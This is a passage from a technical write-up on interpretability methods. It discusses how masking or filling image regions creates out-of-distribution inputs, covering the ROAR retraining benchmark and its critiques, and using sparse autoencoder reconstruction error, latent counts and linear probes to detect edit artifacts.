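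None of the three fills contains a competing object, a shared limitation that comparing them cannot reveal. With any of them, the text tokens' activations were usually enough to recover the object's name. But when Salazar and colleagues kept a photograph of a different object in place, the model's answer matched the copied text activations in only 3.3 percent of 61 cases and otherwise named the object in the photograph. With no competing object, the model could rely on information in the text tokens that it does not normally use for this task. A set of fills should therefore include natural content as well as plain colours and noise.

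### Retraining on edited inputs

An older approach trains models on edited data so that the edits are not new to them at test time. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test attribution methods. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaced the top-ranked share with the mean colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the edited images. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in the new networks' accuracy.

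The results for randomly chosen pixels show why the test involves retraining the network on edited images. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing 90 percent of the pixels, chosen at random, reduced its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. The edited images therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it. By this test, three common attribution methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, were no better than random rankings.

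Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one that produced the rankings. It may learn to use pixels that the original did not, so its accuracy can stay high even if the removed pixels were essential to the original.

The objection is stronger for internal features. Even fine-tuning can change a feature, and a network trained from scratch may have no counterpart to it. Training a new SAE adds to the problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) cites findings that SAEs learn different sets of latents even when only their random starting weights differ.

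ROAR scores can also mislead about attribution methods. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved the scores by processing attribution maps in ways that cannot add information about the network. They trace the improvement to a bias in favour of blurry maps.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) question the reason for retraining. They argue that, for one trained model, the output clearly changed because the researcher replaced part of the input. Asking what would have happened if the model had been trained on inputs like the edited one means asking about a different model.

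They still see a problem with unfamiliar edits. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but the model's response to something it never saw in training depends partly on its random starting weights. In their example, a text classifier is trained on single words, and a researcher replaces the word with a mask token that never appeared in training. The word's measured importance then depends on an output that the data did not shape. By the same reasoning, the clock latent does drop after a blackout, but the drop may reveal little about what the model learned about clocks.

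Their solution is to include edited inputs in the original training. For each text, they added a copy with 50 to 95 percent of the tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. This solution helps someone who is about to train a model, but not someone who wants to study a feature in an existing one.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from inputs to existing models. Attention masking and mask tokens preserved accuracy best. Averaging over words proposed by a language model, which resembles inpainting, was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. They treat lower accuracy as a sign of less familiar input, but the proposed words can also lower accuracy by changing a text's meaning, so the comparison may be unfair to generated fills.

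### Sparse autoencoders on edited inputs

An edit can also produce activations that an SAE describes badly, because the SAE learned to describe activations from natural inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an SAE to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how its features behave outside the training data. The latent may therefore change even if the vision model still represents the relevant content the same way.

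An edit may add an artifact vector e to the activation vector h. As long as latent k stays above zero, the artifact changes the latent's value by w_k · e, whatever e represents. For example, if losing the region's content lowers the latent by 2.0 and the artifact lowers it by another 3.0, the measured effect is 5.0.

The SAE's reconstruction error can help to detect such cases. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), computed for each input:

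$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and μ is the mean activation in its training data. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU above 1 means it is worse than using the mean. *Beyond Semantics* reports values between 0.030 and 0.215 on ordinary ImageNet photographs for SAEs trained on 12 image encoders.

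Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on CLIP activations from three image collections combined. Its FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.93 on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Error can therefore be very high even on natural photographs from a collection the SAE trained on. The error also mattered in practice, since amplifying each image's active latents improved classification on the first two collections but worsened it on CUB-200.

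They then skipped this step for images whose FVU exceeded a threshold set on unlabelled training images. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, 0.04 percent of the bird photographs passed. Researchers can use the same check for region interventions by computing the FVU before and after each edit and flagging edited inputs above the usual range. The threshold has to be the same for target and matched regions, because discarding more of one kind would bias the corrected effect.

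A low FVU does not prove that an edit is harmless. If the artifact resembles a combination of the SAE's directions, the SAE can reconstruct it accurately even though the artifact changes the latent. In the CLIP experiment, 54 percent of satellite images passed the strictest threshold, but amplifying their latents lowered accuracy on the whole collection from 31.61 to 30.39 percent.

Edits can also leave a recognisable pattern in the latents. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on several layers of a vision transformer and compared ordinary photographs with corrupted ones. In layers 4 and 7, the latents of corrupted images clustered by type of corruption, but in the final layer they largely overlapped with those of ordinary images. Features in earlier layers may therefore be more likely to respond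 to a fill itself. However, the corruptions covered whole images, and the evidence for the clusters is a two-dimensional plot.

In language models, unfamiliar inputs can activate additional latents. *At the Edge of Understanding* trained a small GPT-2 model and its SAEs on stories without typing errors. As the number of errors in the input increased, more distinct latents became active. Counting active latents before and after an edit is therefore another simple check, but it doesn't work for an SAE that always keeps a fixed number active.

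An SAE's performance also depends on the type of unfamiliar input. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) trained linear classifiers on ordinary photographs, using either DINOv2's original activations or its SAE latents. The classifiers using latents were slightly more accurate on pencil sketches (63.38 against 62.18 percent) but much less accurate on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images (66.31 against 75.15 percent). An SAE that works well with one fill may therefore work poorly with another.

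One remedy is to train the SAE on edited images as well. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on a mixture of clean and corrupted images before comparing the latents of matching patches. This changes less than ROAR does because the vision model stays the same, but the new SAE may not contain the latent the researcher wanted to test.

A linear classifier trained on the original activations to detect the same content provides a check without replacing the SAE. If the latent's activation falls after an edit but the classifier's score does not, the SAE may be responsible for the drop. If both fall, the vision model's activations have changed, and the matched regions can help show whether the cause was the missing content or the edit itself.
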